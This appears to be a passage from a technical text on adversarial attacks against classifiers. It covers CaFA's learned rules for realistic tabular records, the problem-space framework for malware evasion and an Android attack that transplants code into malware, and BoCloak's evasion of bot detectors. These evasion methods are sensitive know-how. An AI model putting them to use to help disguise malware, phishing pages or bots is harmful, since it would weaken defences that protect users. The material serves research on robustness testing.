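Someone has to write down all these rules, and a dataset with hundreds of fields may have many that nobody has recorded. CaFA, the attack system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, extracts them from the training data. It looks for *denial constraints*, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For loans, one such rule might be

not (amount > amount′ and rate = rate′ and term = term′ and instalment < instalment′),

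where the marks refer to the second record. In words, a larger loan with the same rate and term cannot have a lower instalment.

The system can find this rule without knowing the formula, but the rule is less precise than the formula. Suppose the training data contains 36-month loans at 1% a month for $9,000 and $11,000, with instalments of $299 and $365. The rule requires the instalment on a $10,000 loan to be between those two amounts. It would reject $222 but accept $310, although the correct instalment is $332.

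Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of learned rules by whether it is *complete*, meaning that every real record obeys it, and *sound*, meaning that every record that obeys it could be real. Either is easy to achieve alone, because an empty set of rules is complete and a set that rejects every record is sound. To estimate soundness, the researchers write down a few rules that they know to be true, alter real records to break them, and count how many of the altered records the learned rules reject.

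CaFA lets up to 1% of the training data violate a rule, since a single faulty record could otherwise eliminate a useful rule. Each rule compares a new record with every training record, so checking one new record against a hundred rules would require 870,000 comparisons on the phishing data, which has 8,700 training pages. CaFA therefore keeps only the highest-ranked rules and, for each rule, only the most useful records for comparison.

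CaFA first uses gradients to look for a record that has valid values and fools the model. If the record breaks a learned rule, a constraint solver repairs it. The solver may change up to half of the features, but CaFA searches for the fewest changes that will repair the record, because each extra change could undo the attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack succeeded on up to 87.6% of records while obeying learned rules, whereas earlier attacks had never exceeded 60% under the same type of rules. Earlier research had found that attacks rarely succeeded under such rules and concluded that the rules make models more robust, but much of that apparent robustness came from weak attacks, as it did when FraudBench filtered its results. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that examples obeying their denial constraints were easier to turn into real phishing pages than those from earlier methods.

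Learned rules describe the records that people have produced so far, and an attacker may be able to produce others. If no customer in the data has ever spent more than $1,000 from a new phone, the system may learn that this is impossible, but a fraudster can do it. The rules also don't specify which fields an attacker can change or in which direction, because they compare records without describing how one turns into another. CaFA only ensures that inputs obey the rules it has learned, so Yadav and colleagues, who used it in November 2026 to test models on tabular data, go too far in describing it as ensuring that inputs are valid.

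### From a record to a real object

For malware the gap between a record and a real object is especially wide. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of it. They distinguish the *feature space*, which contains the records that the classifier reads, from the *problem space*, which contains the programs, documents or images themselves. They say that anyone who designs an attack on real objects should specify four things:

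- *Available transformations*: what the attacker can do to the object, such as adding code but not removing it.
- *Preserved semantics*: what the object must still do, and which tests check this.
- *Plausibility*: whether the object would look normal to a person who inspected it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: whether the change survives automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

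The last two go beyond the requirements for a realistic record. Grosse and colleagues, for instance, disguised Android malware by adding entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The apps still work, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could detect and remove unused permissions before classification.

Changing an object usually changes more features than the attacker intended. To add a harmless-looking function to an app, the attacker also has to add the code that prepares its inputs and the libraries it needs. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes *side-effect features*. If z is the original object with record x, T the transformation and φ the program that computes the record, then

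φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects. The side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance. A record that only just gets past the classifier may therefore fail once the attacker builds the object, so it is safer to aim well beyond the threshold.

The paper also proves that a real object can fool the classifier only if some permitted change to its record does. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, without side effects. An attacker can do this with the pixels of an image but rarely with software.

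Suppose a defender runs an exact search, and the permitted changes include everything an attacker could really do. If the search finds no record within the budget that evades the classifier, then no real object within that budget can evade it either. A failed hill climb doesn't guarantee this. If either kind of search does find a record that evades the classifier, the defender still has to check whether someone could build the corresponding object.

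Hill climbing can avoid the gap by changing the objects themselves, such as programs or documents. The search computes the record from each changed object, so the score includes the side effects of the change. EvadeHC does this with PDF files. This approach is slower, because building and testing a file takes much longer than changing a number in a row.

Pierazzi and colleagues applied their framework in an attack on Android malware detectors that use yes/no features. The attack cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplants them into malicious ones. It only adds code, so that the malware keeps working. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. On 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both a leading detector and a version that spread its weights more evenly to make evasion harder. It produced thousands of disguised apps, taking a few minutes each on average.

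### Bots that cannot choose their followers

Newer bot detectors also use the network around an account, including whom it follows and who follows it. The direction of a change matters because a bot's owner decides whom the bot follows but can't make a human follow it back.

*BOCLOAK* (Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when attacks respect this limit. It reports that a single human follower can mislead a leading detector in 81.5% of cases. This figure comes from counting existing accounts, so the follower may not have caused the error, but an attack without limits would naturally try to add one. The researchers then took 50 bots that the detector had recognised and let each attack add or remove one connection per bot. The table shows the percentage of these bots that the detector then classified as human, for Nettack, an established attack on networks, and for the paper's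 own method, BoCloak.

| Data | Nettack without limits | Nettack with realistic limits | BoCloak with realistic limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 95% | 4% | 99% |
| TwiBot-22 | 80% | 9% | 87% |
| BotSim-24 | 57% | 0% | 58% |

BoCloak shows that the detector is not very strong even with the limits, although tests with Nettack alone would suggest that it is very weak without them and very strong with them. BoCloak looks for bots that the detector already mistakes for humans and copies part of their surroundings, using only connections that a bot's owner could create. It needs the network and the labels on which the detector was trained, but it does not query the detector.

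The experiment changes the bots' connections but keeps their tweets and profiles fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the tweets change too, which can affect both detection and evasion. A bot's owner can change the tweets and connections together, so a full test would need moves for both.
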